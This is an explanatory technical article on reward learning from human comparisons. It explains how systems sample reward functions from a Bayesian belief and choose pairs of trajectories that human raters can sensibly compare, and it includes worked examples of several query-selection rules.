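# Generating sensible trajectory comparisons for human raters by sampling reward functions

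## Why the quality of the compared behaviour matters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a physics simulator, a reward function scores what it does, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total score. Supplying a reward function is easy for Pong, because the game already has a score, but much harder for scrambling an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). There is no obvious formula over a robot's sensor readings that is high when the egg is well scrambled and low otherwise, and a rough formula often produces an agent that scores well but scrambles the egg badly.

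Learning a reward function from comparisons uses a person's judgement instead of a hand-written formula. The system shows a person, called the rater, two pieces of behaviour, and the rater picks the better one. From many such choices, the system infers a reward function that would explain them and trains the agent on it. The rater only needs to recognise the desired behaviour, even if they couldn't perform it themselves. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The wider field is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers use versions of it to train language models.

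The system has to produce two pieces of behaviour for the rater to compare. An agent that has barely started training moves aimlessly, and an optimiser that searches for the most informative comparison can produce even stranger behaviour. One remedy is to sample a few reward functions from the system's current belief about what the rater wants, compute the best behaviour for each, and show the rater the results.

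### From answers to a reward function

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that an agent produces, and a segment is a short piece of one. A rollout is a trajectory produced by running a policy in the environment or a simulator. A query is what the rater judges, usually two trajectories or segments.

People answer inconsistently, so the system needs a model of how someone with a given reward function in mind would answer. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians use to turn paired comparisons into scores. Write $r(s,a)$ for the reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of those rewards over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that the rater prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ is then

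$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

The expression on the right is the sigmoid, or logistic, function of the difference in total reward. If the totals are equal, the model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 raises the better segment's chance to about 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to estimate who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

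Learning runs the formula backwards. The rater's answers are on record and the reward function is unknown, so the system searches for the $r$ under which those answers were most probable. In practice it minimises

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all the answers, and $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if the rater chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ for the second and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for a tie. This yields a single reward function. A Bayesian system keeps a whole probability distribution over reward functions, its belief, and multiplies the probability of each candidate by the probability that the candidate gave to the answer just received.

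*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, multiplies the totals in the formula by a rationality constant $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the rater answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows the rater's error rate falls towards zero. Christiano and colleagues assume a flat 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people slip even when the right answer is obvious. A more recent variant, *SP3O* (2026), adds to each segment's total an estimate of the reward the policy would earn if it continued. This assumes that viewers can extrapolate from what they have seen, which is hard when the policy is moving at random.

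The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. Two segments worth 49 and 50 therefore get the same prediction as two worth −50 and −49. Because the formula doesn't account for whether both segments are bad, a system that relies on it alone has no mechanism for avoiding such pairs.

### A loop that compares the agent's own attempts

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled this kind of learning up to neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. Their system runs three processes at once. In one, the policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the predicted reward. In another, the system cuts segments one to two seconds long from the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a rater, who can choose either one, call a tie or click "can't tell". In the third,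 the system refits the reward function to all the answers so far. The new reward function changes the policy, which then produces new segments for the rater to compare.

Human comparisons have to be collected throughout training. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the beginning, the learned reward function captured only part of the real one. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Comparisons of early behaviour provide little information about the states that a better policy will reach later.

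The arrangement takes little extra work, since the agent generates the behaviour anyway. But at the start of training, none of the behaviour available for segments is competent. In the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons from a randomly initialised policy, or about 175 in a run with 700 human answers. In the Atari games, they collected 500 of 5,500 this way.

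### Two sources of poor queries

Christiano and colleagues' instructions to their paid raters give some idea of what a rater sees in those first few hundred comparisons. For the task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, they warned raters to expect many ties in which the pendulum had already fallen, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. A tie is still useful for training the reward function, provided that ties are not too common. The system leaves a "can't tell" out of the data, so the few seconds the rater spent on it are wasted.

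Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, describe the problem more generally. A new agent acts at random, reaches few states and does nothing coherent, so its queries are "likely difficult for human teachers to judge". They give this as a reason for their method without measuring the difficulty, but the claim is hard to dispute. Their fix is to train the agent before the first query, using a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The rater then sees varied movement from the first query on, but this movement need not be an attempt at the task, because the agent has no information yet about what the task is.

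Some simulated raters, the programs that stand in for people in experiments, have this problem built in. The *B-Pref* benchmark includes one that refuses a query whenever

$$\max\{R(\sigma^0), R(\sigma^1)\} < \delta_{\text{skip}},$$

that is, when even the better segment falls below some threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$. The condition looks at the level of the totals, which the Bradley-Terry formula ignores. On a difficult four-legged walking task, agents did better with a simulated rater who skipped than with one who answered every query without error. A program cannot get confused, so human bewilderment does not explain that result. It suggests, at least for that task, that even correct answers to some of these queries were not worth having. The rule is still in use: *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies it with the threshold set relative to the average return in its pool of behaviour.

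*PB²* (2025) describes pairs of segments from the agent's own training experience as the standard set-up, and adds that success depends strongly on how the system generates and selects them. The selection schemes that *SENIOR* (2025) lists favour segments on which reward estimates disagree, segments that cover unusual states, or segments from recent experience. Such schemes can't show the rater anything better than the best behaviour the agent has already produced.

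Trying to choose informative queries can also produce poor ones. Because a person's time is limited, a system should prefer questions whose answers will teach it a lot. It ranks candidate queries with a score called an acquisition function, such as information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function from an answer. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward networks on the same answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Their candidates still came from rollouts, but other systems construct the trajectories themselves by searching over steering and acceleration for the pair with the highest score.

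Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) show what this can lead to in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. Their raters judge how a blue car should drive on a three-lane road while a red car moves from the right-hand lane into the middle one. In one query built to maximise information gain, the rater has to choose between the blue car crashing into the red car repeatedly and the blue car leaving the road and reversing until it is level with its starting point.

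A choice between a pile-up and reversing along the verge does give some information about a rater's preferences. The reward function here is a weighted sum of features, including lane-keeping and collision avoidance. One trajectory does terribly on collisions and the other on lane-keeping, so the answer shows which the rater minds more. The search selected this pair because it separates the candidate reward functions. Nothing in the objective favours trajectories that score well under any of those functions, so the search can select two that no driver would follow. Katz and colleagues object that such queries are generated with "a direct incentive" to be informative but none to be realistic. They needed realistic queries because they wanted to capture how particular people like to drive, and a choice between these two trajectories reveals very little about how much room someone leaves when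 overtaking.

Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) had raised the same objection two years earlier about simulated air taxis, in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*. An aircraft on approach is supposed to land, but that requirement is hard to encode in an optimisation that chooses control inputs only to make the expert's answer informative. The optimisation can therefore produce trajectories that never reach the ground, and comparing them wastes the expert's time.

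The literature sometimes conflates these two problems. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that trajectories from early training can be very bad, and irrelevant to the task or even at odds with it, and they cite the 2021 driving paper for this. But that paper's complaint is about queries optimised to be informative. Its query trajectories come directly from an optimiser, not a partly trained agent, so the problem of early rollouts could not have arisen. The two problems need different remedies. More training fixes bad rollouts, though it delays the queries, but it does not stop unconstrained optimisation of an acquisition function from producing a car crash.

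### What a system can select for

Kaufmann and colleagues list six factors that an acquisition function may need to consider, and they tabulate which of these each of about twenty works addresses.

| Factor | What it asks of a query | Works ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The answer should reduce doubt about the reward function | Nearly all |
| On-policy data | The behaviour should be relevant to the current policy | 3 |
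| Query simplicity | A person should find it easy to answer | 2 |
| Trajectory quality | The behaviour should not be very bad or beside the point | 6 |
| Query diversity | Queries should not repeat one another | 2 |
| Query cost | The rater should not have to wait for the next query | 1 |

Informativeness remains the dominant criterion for choosing queries. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, name the selection of informative queries as a central challenge of the field.

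The works with a tick for trajectory quality use a range of methods. *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction* (Wilde and Kulić) asks users to rank alternative paths for a mobile robot. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019) is a longer study of the same approach. The approach has a tick because every option is a path from the start to the goal, so the user never has to judge a robot that wanders off. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum) generates trajectories from optimal policies for reward functions drawn from the belief. The 2021 driving paper has a tick, as do Novoseller and colleagues (2020) and Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024), who use forms of posterior sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues use it to choose between the responses of a language model.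 Reddy and colleagues (2020) also have a tick, although their method deliberately shows the rater some low-reward behaviour as well.

None of the six has a tick for query simplicity as well. The two properties are easy to confuse because both concern the person answering, but trajectory quality is how far each trajectory, taken alone, resembles a purposeful attempt at the task, while simplicity is how easy it is to choose between the pair. Two trajectories in which a car overtakes cleanly, one leaving slightly more room than the other, are both good but may be very hard to choose between. Most people could choose at once between a car that drives into a wall and one that stands still in a field, though both are useless as driving.

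Experiments with people show that similar pairs are hard to compare. In *DAPPER* (2025), a study of query design for robot skills, participants called around 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did express a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference passed a moderate threshold. *CLARIFY* (2025) varied the difference in return between two segments and found that as it grew, people gave clear answers more often and those answers were more accurate. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) takes its queries from successive rounds of a trajectory optimiser. It avoids using only the final round, because by then the candidates look so alike that labels become unreliable. Any method that shows only good behaviour risks the same problem, since good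 solutions to one problem tend to resemble each other.

The crash-or-reverse query is an example of the opposite. It came from the information-gain objective of Bıyık and colleagues (2019), one of the two works that the survey credits with simplicity. The credit is fair, because information gain favours questions that the rater can answer with confidence, but such questions can still involve a crash.

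### The procedure in outline

The driving and landing studies both search over reward functions instead of searching directly for an informative pair of trajectories. Each trajectory the rater sees is the best an optimiser could find for some reward function that is still consistent with the answers so far. This rules out flailing, because random movement is seldom the best way to earn any reward, and it makes it harder for the system to construct a disaster just for contrast. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which uses a related kind of query, likewise argues that people should be able to cope because a trajectory that is optimal for some reward is easier to understand than a random one. The paper presents this only as an argument. The rater may still dislike what they see. Early on, the system's belief is broad, and the best behaviour for a reward function far from the rater's own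 may look odd. But a person can usually make sense of the oddness, as with a car that stays perfectly in its lane and ignores the speed of the traffic.

Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer set the procedure out as a loop, and the driving study follows it closely.

1. Sample. Draw a large number of reward functions from the belief. Before the first answer, every reward function in the allowed range is equally likely.
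2. Choose. Pick two of the samples that are both plausible and far enough apart to lead to visibly different behaviour.
3. Solve. For each of the two, compute the behaviour that earns the most total reward, either as a policy or as a single trajectory.
4. Show. Present the two results side by side, from the same starting point, and ask the rater which is better. In the landing study the expert saw several rollouts of each policy and said which policy looked more realistic.
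5. Update. Raise the probability of the reward functions that predicted the answer, lower the rest, and go back to sampling.

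## Sampling reward functions and choosing two to compare

To sample a reward function, a system first needs a way to write one down as a short list of numbers. The usual way is to treat reward as a weighted sum of features, which are quantities that a designer has chosen to measure, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. If $\Phi(\tau)$ lists the feature totals over a trajectory $\tau$, and the vector $w$ lists the weight that the rater puts on each feature, then the trajectory's total reward is

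$$R_w(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau).$$

The designer supplies the features, so only the weights are unknown. Each reward function is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the system's belief is a probability distribution over that space. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, call this a common assumption that keeps Bayesian learning tractable. (APReL is a software library that puts most of the query rules in this area into one notation.) But if the designer leaves out a feature that matters to the rater, the system cannot learn it from any number of answers.

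### Updating the belief

Suppose the rater compares $\tau_a$ with $\tau_b$. Let $I$ be $+1$ if the rater prefers $\tau_a$ and $-1$ if the rater prefers $\tau_b$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$p(w \mid I) \propto p(I \mid w)\,p(w), \qquad p(I \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-I\,w\cdot(\Phi(\tau_a) - \Phi(\tau_b))}}.$$

The expression on the right is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the total reward computed from weighted features. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities that sum to one, the system would divide each product by the total over all weight vectors. No answer reduces any weight vector's probability to zero, so later answers can undo the effect of a mistaken one.

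Doubling every weight in a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged but doubles the differences in reward, which makes the model's predictions more confident. In their landing study, Katz and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. They also allow only positive weights, because they know that each of their features is a penalty. With three unknown weights, the belief then covers a triangle.

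In the landing study, the expert's answers tune only three of the reward function's five parameters: the penalties for jerk, acceleration and speed near the ground. The designers set the other two by hand, using what they already knew. They fixed the reward for landing at 10,000, large enough that every sampled reward function produces a landing, and added a small penalty for flying backwards after seeing aircraft do this in early tests.

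In Bayesian terms, fixing a parameter puts all the prior probability on one value. This saves queries, because the expert doesn't have to answer questions to establish that aircraft should land, but no answer can correct a value that the designer got wrong. A less rigid option, included in Bıyık and colleagues' library, is to start from recorded demonstrations of good behaviour. Weight vectors that would explain the demonstrations start with a higher probability, which the rater's answers can still lower.

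### Drawing samples from the belief

The update formula gives the relative probability of any two weight vectors, but not a way to draw one at random. After several answers, the belief is a product of several sigmoid curves, which has no ready-made sampler. The system could evaluate the product at every point on a grid over the space. With 100 values per weight, the grid would have 10,000 points for two free weights and 100 million for four.

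Markov chain Monte Carlo replaces the grid with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, proposes a random step from the current weight vector $w$ to a nearby $w'$ and computes the ratio of the probability of $w'$ to that of $w$. If the ratio is above 1, the walk moves to $w'$. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, it records $w$ again. The normalising total is the same for both points and cancels out of the ratio, so the system doesn't need to compute it.

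The sampler rejects nearly all large steps because they land somewhere improbable, but with tiny steps it takes a long time to cross the space. The best step size also changes during learning, because the belief narrows as answers come in. In both the driving and landing studies, Katz and colleagues therefore use adaptive Metropolis, which sets the size and direction of its steps from the spread of the samples it has already drawn. They run the sampler again after each answer. This works for a handful of weights, but a neural reward model has far too many, so researchers usually approximate the belief with a few separately trained networks.

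### The rule for picking a pair

A thousand samples make 499,500 possible pairs, and the system has to pick one. In both studies, Katz and colleagues pick the pair that maximises

$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j) + \mu\,\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert_2.$$

The first term is the product of the two samples' probabilities. It is high only if both reward functions are plausible given the answers so far, so it favours behaviour that the rater might want. The second term is the straight-line distance between the two weight vectors, multiplied by a constant $\mu \ge 0$. It favours reward functions that differ, in the hope that their best behaviours will also look different.

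Without the distance term, the search would choose the two samples closest to the peak of the belief. These are almost the same reward function, so the rater would see the same behaviour twice. The probability term stops the search from choosing the two most extreme samples. It is needed even though the samples are drawn from the belief, because a large set of samples always contains a few unlikely ones, and a search for the most distant pair will find them.

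The idea goes back to *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012), which introduced a method called query by disagreement. The system samples a starting state and two policies from its belief distribution, then runs both policies from that state. If the trajectories diverge by more than a threshold, it shows the expert the pair. Otherwise it tries another state and two more policies, and after too many failures it uses the most divergent pair it has found. The threshold is meant to avoid showing the expert pairs that look too alike to judge.

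Like Wilson and colleagues, Katz and colleagues look for two likely candidates that disagree, but they sample reward functions instead of policies. This greatly changes what the rater sees, because a policy computed from a sampled reward function is at least good at earning that reward. Wilson and colleagues' belief starts as a bell curve over the policy's parameters, and a policy drawn from it may not be good at anything. Katz and colleagues also measure disagreement between the reward functions' weights rather than between trajectories. This takes much less computation, since the system can choose a pair before it has worked out any behaviour, but reward functions with very different weights may not produce visibly different behaviour.

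In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, which all used simulated experts, the benefit of choosing queries carefully varied a lot between tasks. When the task was to rock an underpowered car out of a valley, it took more than 500 queries from randomly drawn policies to match 50 from their most selective method, which estimates how much each possible answer would change the belief. Many random queries showed almost identical trajectories, because large regions of the policy space produce the same driving. Query by disagreement did slightly worse than the selective method on most tasks but ran about ten times faster. On two other tasks, swinging up a jointed robot and balancing a bicycle, both methods beat random queries only slightly.

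### A worked example with three candidates

Suppose a car journey has two features, smoothness and speed, and only three weight vectors are possible. Candidate A puts 0.8 on smoothness and 0.2 on speed, B puts 0.5 on each, and C puts 0.2 on smoothness and 0.8 on speed. All three start with the same probability. In one query, the rater prefers the trajectory that scores 2 more on smoothness and 1 less on speed, so the feature difference is $(2, -1)$.

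For A, the difference in reward is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1.4$. The likelihood, which is the probability that a rater with A's weights would have given this answer, is the sigmoid of 1.4, or 0.802. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives the new belief.

| Candidate | Weights | Difference in reward | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.802 | 0.439 |
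| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.341 |
| C | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.220 |

With the same numbers, the Metropolis walk always accepts a proposed step from C to A, but accepts a proposed step from A to C only half the time, since 0.401 is half of 0.802. In the long run, the walk therefore records A twice as often as C, which matches the ratio of their posteriors.

To apply the pair rule, the system needs the product of posteriors and the distance for each pair.

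| Pair | Product of posteriors | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.150 | 0.424 |
| A and C | 0.097 | 0.849 |
| B and C | 0.075 | 0.424 |

The rule never picks B and C, because that pair is less plausible than A and B and no further apart. A and B are more plausible than A and C by 0.053, but A and C are further apart by 0.424, so the rule switches from A and B to A and C once $\mu$ exceeds $0.053/0.424$, or about 0.125.

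This threshold depends on how the system computes $p(w)$. In the driving study, Katz and colleagues use unnormalised posteriors, multiplying the likelihoods without the normalising division. With the uniform prior counted as 1, the product for A and B becomes $0.802 \times 0.622 = 0.499$, the product for A and C becomes 0.322, and the switch comes at about $\mu = 0.42$. The normalised and unnormalised versions represent the same belief, but they choose different queries for any $\mu$ between 0.125 and 0.42.

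The unnormalised version also drifts, because each answer multiplies every score by another number below 1, which shrinks the plausibility term but leaves the distances unchanged. The next table shows where the switch happens if the rater keeps giving the same answer to the same query.

| Answers so far | Posterior of C | Switch, normalised | Switch, unnormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
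| 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.34 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

Suppose a designer sets $\mu$ to 0.1 and uses unnormalised scores. For the first four answers, the rule compares A with B. After the fifth, it switches to comparing A with C, even though the answers have reduced C's probability to about 2%. The rater would then start to see behaviour that their answers had nearly ruled out.

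The landing study instead estimates $p(w)$ by fitting a smooth density to the samples, which reverses the drift. Over the two free weights, a uniform belief has a density of 2 everywhere, so the product of the two densities is 4 for every pair. When the belief narrows to a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction, the peak density is about 64, and the product for a pair near the peak is about 4,000. A fixed $\mu$ can therefore select reward functions that are far apart in early queries and nearly the same in later ones.

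This explains how Katz and colleagues could choose a $\mu$ of 500 in the landing study, which seems far too large next to 0.125. They tried a range of values and found that low ones performed badly, probably because the two samples were too close together to make an informative query. Performance improved as they increased $\mu$, then levelled off at a $\mu$ of around 500. That value is specific to their problem and their density estimate.

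So it is unsafe to copy a value of $\mu$ from one project to another, or even to assume that its effect will stay the same through a single run. A simple fix is to rescale both terms before every query, dividing each probability by the highest one among the samples and each distance by the largest. In the example, this keeps the switching point between about 0.16 and 0.70 over ten answers, whereas without rescaling it falls by a factor of nearly 200. Checking the pairs that the rule picks late in a run also helps, since either kind of drift is obvious in them.

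### Splitting the samples in half

The landing study also tests Q-Eval, which doesn't need $\mu$. This method comes from earlier work on evaluating products with several attributes, and it assumes that the rater never makes a mistake. Each answer therefore rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the best question is the one that comes closest to cutting the remaining region in half.

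Katz and colleagues adapt this to a rater who makes mistakes by using the samples to represent the region. The points equally far from any two samples form a flat boundary between them. The system averages the samples to estimate the centre of the belief, finds the $k$ boundaries closest to that centre, and counts the samples on each side of each one. It then queries the pair whose boundary splits the samples most evenly.

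In the three-candidate example, a thousand samples would contain about 439 copies of A, 341 of B and 220 of C. The boundary between A and B splits the samples 439 to 561. The boundary between A and C passes through B, and if half of B's copies count towards each side, the split is about 610 to 390. The method therefore chooses A and B if $k$ is at least 2. With $k = 1$ it would choose A and C, whose boundary passes closer to the average.

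The weakness of this method is that the boundary it uses to divide the samples is only a guess at where the rater's answer would change. A rater is indifferent between two trajectories when $w \cdot (\Phi(\tau_a) - \Phi(\tau_b)) = 0$, so the true boundary depends on trajectories the system hasn't computed yet. For the query with feature difference $(2, -1)$, the rater is indifferent when the weight on smoothness is one third, which need not be halfway between the two sampled weight vectors. The method can also choose two nearly identical reward functions, because such a pair on either side of the centre can split the samples perfectly.

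In simulation, both of the landing study's methods approached the true weights, but the pair rule did so faster once the researchers had tuned $\mu$. They measured success by the angle between the estimated and true weights. This measure gives some advantage to a rule that favors weights that are far apart, and it doesn't show which method would have produced better landings sooner.

### When different weights lead to the same behaviour

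Both of these methods assume that distant weight vectors produce different behaviour, which is often false. If a robot has two routes to a shelf, there may be thousands of ways to weigh time against safety, but under each of them the robot takes one of the same two routes. The landing study avoided this problem by using aircraft actions chosen so that even small changes in the reward function would change the policy.

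Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show that the problem also arises when the robot can move freely. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task with continuous steering and acceleration. The errors in the weights were evenly spread, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, almost as if the car had only a few paths to choose from. The system could therefore learn a lot about the weights and still learn very little about how to drive.

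*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, handles this by dividing the weight space into regions, so that all the weights in a region have the same best path. The belief then consists of one probability per region, and the system asks the question that should eliminate the most regions. Its model of the rater's errors doesn't depend on the scale of the costs. But Wilde and colleagues later pointed out that in some problems any question affects only a few regions, so learning is slow. The method also needs a set of distinct paths, and the paper leaves continuous spaces, where paths can differ only slightly, to future work.

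The maximum-regret rule compares the consequences of being wrong. Wilde and colleagues work with costs, so lower is better. Let $P$ be the best path for weights $w^P$, and let $c^*(w^Q)$ be the lowest possible cost under weights $w^Q$. The regret of choosing $P$ when the rater's true weights are $w^Q$ is

$$r(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{c^*(w^Q)}.$$

A regret of 1.25 means that the robot's path costs the rater 25% more than it had to. The rule adds the regret in both directions and multiplies the sum by both posteriors:

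$$p(w^P)\,p(w^Q)\,\left[r(w^P, w^Q) + r(w^Q, w^P)\right].$$

The score is a product rather than a weighted sum, so it needs no $\mu$. Multiplying every posterior by the same constant scales all the scores equally and doesn't change the choice.

An example with the same three candidates and posteriors shows the difference from the pair rule. The weights are now penalties per unit of discomfort and delay, and there are only two paths. Path P has 1 unit of discomfort and 4 of delay, and path Q has 3 of discomfort and 1 of delay. Under A's weights, the total penalty is 1.6 for P and 2.6 for Q, so P is best. Under B's weights the penalties are 2.5 and 2.0, and under C's they are 3.4 and 1.4, so Q is best for both.

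The only useful question here is whether the rater prefers P or Q. The pair rule uses only the weights, so it treats B and C as being as different as A and B, even though a rater comparing the best behaviour for B and C would see path Q twice. Equivalence regions merge B and C into one region, which has a probability of 0.561, against 0.439 for A. Under maximum regret, A and B score $0.150 \times 2.875 = 0.43$, A and C score 0.39, and B and C score 0.15, so either of the two highest-scoring pairs leads to the choice between P and Q.

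B and C still score 0.15 rather than zero because regret is a ratio, and a path that loses nothing has a regret of 1. Two very probable weight vectors that share a path could therefore outscore a less probable pair whose comparison would have been informative. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would fix this, as Wilde and colleagues do when they measure the error of the final path. A system could also discard pairs whose paths are the same.

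Finding the pair with the greatest regret is a non-convex optimisation problem, so Wilde and colleagues sample a set of weights and compute the best path for each in advance. This is practical if planning a path takes a fraction of a second, but not if each solution requires training a policy. In their simulations, choosing pairs by regret led to good paths after fewer queries than competing methods needed. The queries were also easier to answer, since a large regret means that the two paths differ in ways that matter to the rater. However, the simulated raters were programmed to make more errors when two paths were more similar, so the greater ease of answering is partly a result of the test's design.

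Bıyık and colleagues distinguish maximum regret, which is meant to find the best behaviour, from the pair rule, which is meant to learn the reward function. If a robot will only ever do one task, the rater doesn't care which weights produced its path. But two weight vectors that produce the same path now may produce different ones when someone puts an obstacle in the way. If the reward function has to work in new situations, the system should ask about several of them during learning, so that different weights have a chance to produce different behaviour.

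### Drawing both reward functions at random

The simplest way to choose two reward functions is to draw both at random from the belief. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach. In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the system draws one hypothesis from its belief, acts as though it were true, and updates the belief based on the outcome. The dueling version draws and acts twice per round, then asks the rater which of the two trajectories is better.

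The environment's dynamics are also unknown, so the system keeps a probability distribution over them. In each round it draws a model of the environment and a reward function, and computes the best policy for that pair by value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from the end of the task. It then repeats this with fresh draws. Each policy appears with the probability that the system currently assigns to it being the best. The sampled policies therefore behave in varied ways while the distributions are broad, and converge on the same good behaviour as they narrow.

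In the three-candidate example, two independent draws pick A and B 30% of the time, A and C 19% and B and C 15%. In the remaining 36% of rounds, they pick the same candidate twice, and that share rises to 86% after ten identical answers. For learning the reward function quickly, most of those queries waste the rater's time, though random events in the environment can still make the two trajectories differ. Novoseller and colleagues, however, assume that every trial is expensive, as it would be in a clinical experiment, and want the system to do well while it learns. They measure cumulative regret, which here means the total reward lost because the trajectories shown to the rater were worse than the best possible, so comparing the best policy with itself adds no regret.

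They prove that, with high probability, cumulative regret grows in the long run at a rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of actions taken so far. Because the total grows with the square root of $T$, the average loss per action shrinks towards zero. They believed this to be the first guarantee of its kind for reinforcement learning from preferences.

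The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and a rater who can't call a tie. It also assumes that a trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards along it, and that the size of those rewards has a known limit. The strongest assumption is that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is one half plus the difference in their values, which is a straight line instead of the Bradley-Terry curve. For this to be a probability, no two trajectories can differ in value by more than one half. Novoseller and colleagues expect the result to extend to other models, but they haven't proved it.

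The rate is also of little use at the number of queries a person might answer. For a problem with 6 states and 2 actions, it is about $10\sqrt{T}$. No trajectory can lose more than one half, so even the worst possible system would have a regret of at most $T/(2h)$, where $h$ is the number of steps in an episode. With 50-step episodes, the rate only falls below this worst case after about a million actions, or 10,000 queries.

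In practice the method learns much faster than that. Novoseller and colleagues tested it with simulated raters at several levels of noise, on a six-state problem called RiverSwim, on randomly generated problems with ten states, and on a simplified version of the car in the valley. It clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and performed almost as well as an algorithm that is given the true rewards. In RiverSwim, a small reward is easy to reach and a large one is far away. A slightly noisy rater gave better results there than a nearly perfect one, because the noise helped the system avoid getting stuck on the small reward. Some of the best results came from a version that uses Gaussian processes to infer the rewards, which the proof doesn't cover.

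Their reward function also has a separate value for every combination of state and action, with no designed features. A reward function sampled from such a belief can put a high reward almost anywhere, and the system will go straight there. This guarantees that the method explores everywhere, but a person might find the early behaviour hard to interpret, even though each trajectory is optimal for some reward function. Sampling produces recognisable behaviour only to the extent that the reward functions in the belief describe recognisable goals. Double Thompson sampling, a closely related method, picks pairs of responses from language models.

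### One new reward function per round

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues sample only one reward function in each round. They return to linear features and the Bradley-Terry model, and find the weight vector $\hat\theta$ that best explains the answers so far. They then draw a random vector from a bell curve centred on $\hat\theta$, which is wider in directions that past comparisons haven't tested. The system computes a policy for the sampled reward function and shows the rater one trajectory from it and one from the previous round's policy. Reusing the previous policy halves the number of policies to compute, and drawing from a bell curve doesn't require a Markov chain.

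Sampling reward functions also has a computational advantage, separate from the rater's comfort. The obvious alternative is to search all policies for the one whose comparison would be the most informative. Even for small problems with known dynamics, this means maximising a convex function over all possible policies, which is intractable in general. Finding the best policy for a randomly drawn reward function, however, is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The random draw has a constant chance of being at least as optimistic as the intractable search, which is enough for the proof.

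With $d$ features, cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Unlike the result for dueling posterior sampling, this bound holds after any number of rounds and doesn't require a finite set of states. The constant $\kappa$ measures how flat the Bradley-Terry curve is for the most one-sided comparison. It is about 150 if the largest possible difference in reward is 5, and about 22,000 if the difference is 10. The bound is loose when some comparisons are very one-sided, because the rater's answer is almost certain and so reveals little about the size of the difference.

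A second version of the algorithm ignores regret and aims only for a good policy at the end. It centres the bell curve on zero instead of on $\hat\theta$, so the sampled reward function depends on which comparisons the rater has seen but not on which trajectories they preferred. The final policy is provably good, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but performance during training is poor, as expected. This version is also less attractive for human raters because, although each trajectory still pursues some goal, the rater may have already rejected that goal.

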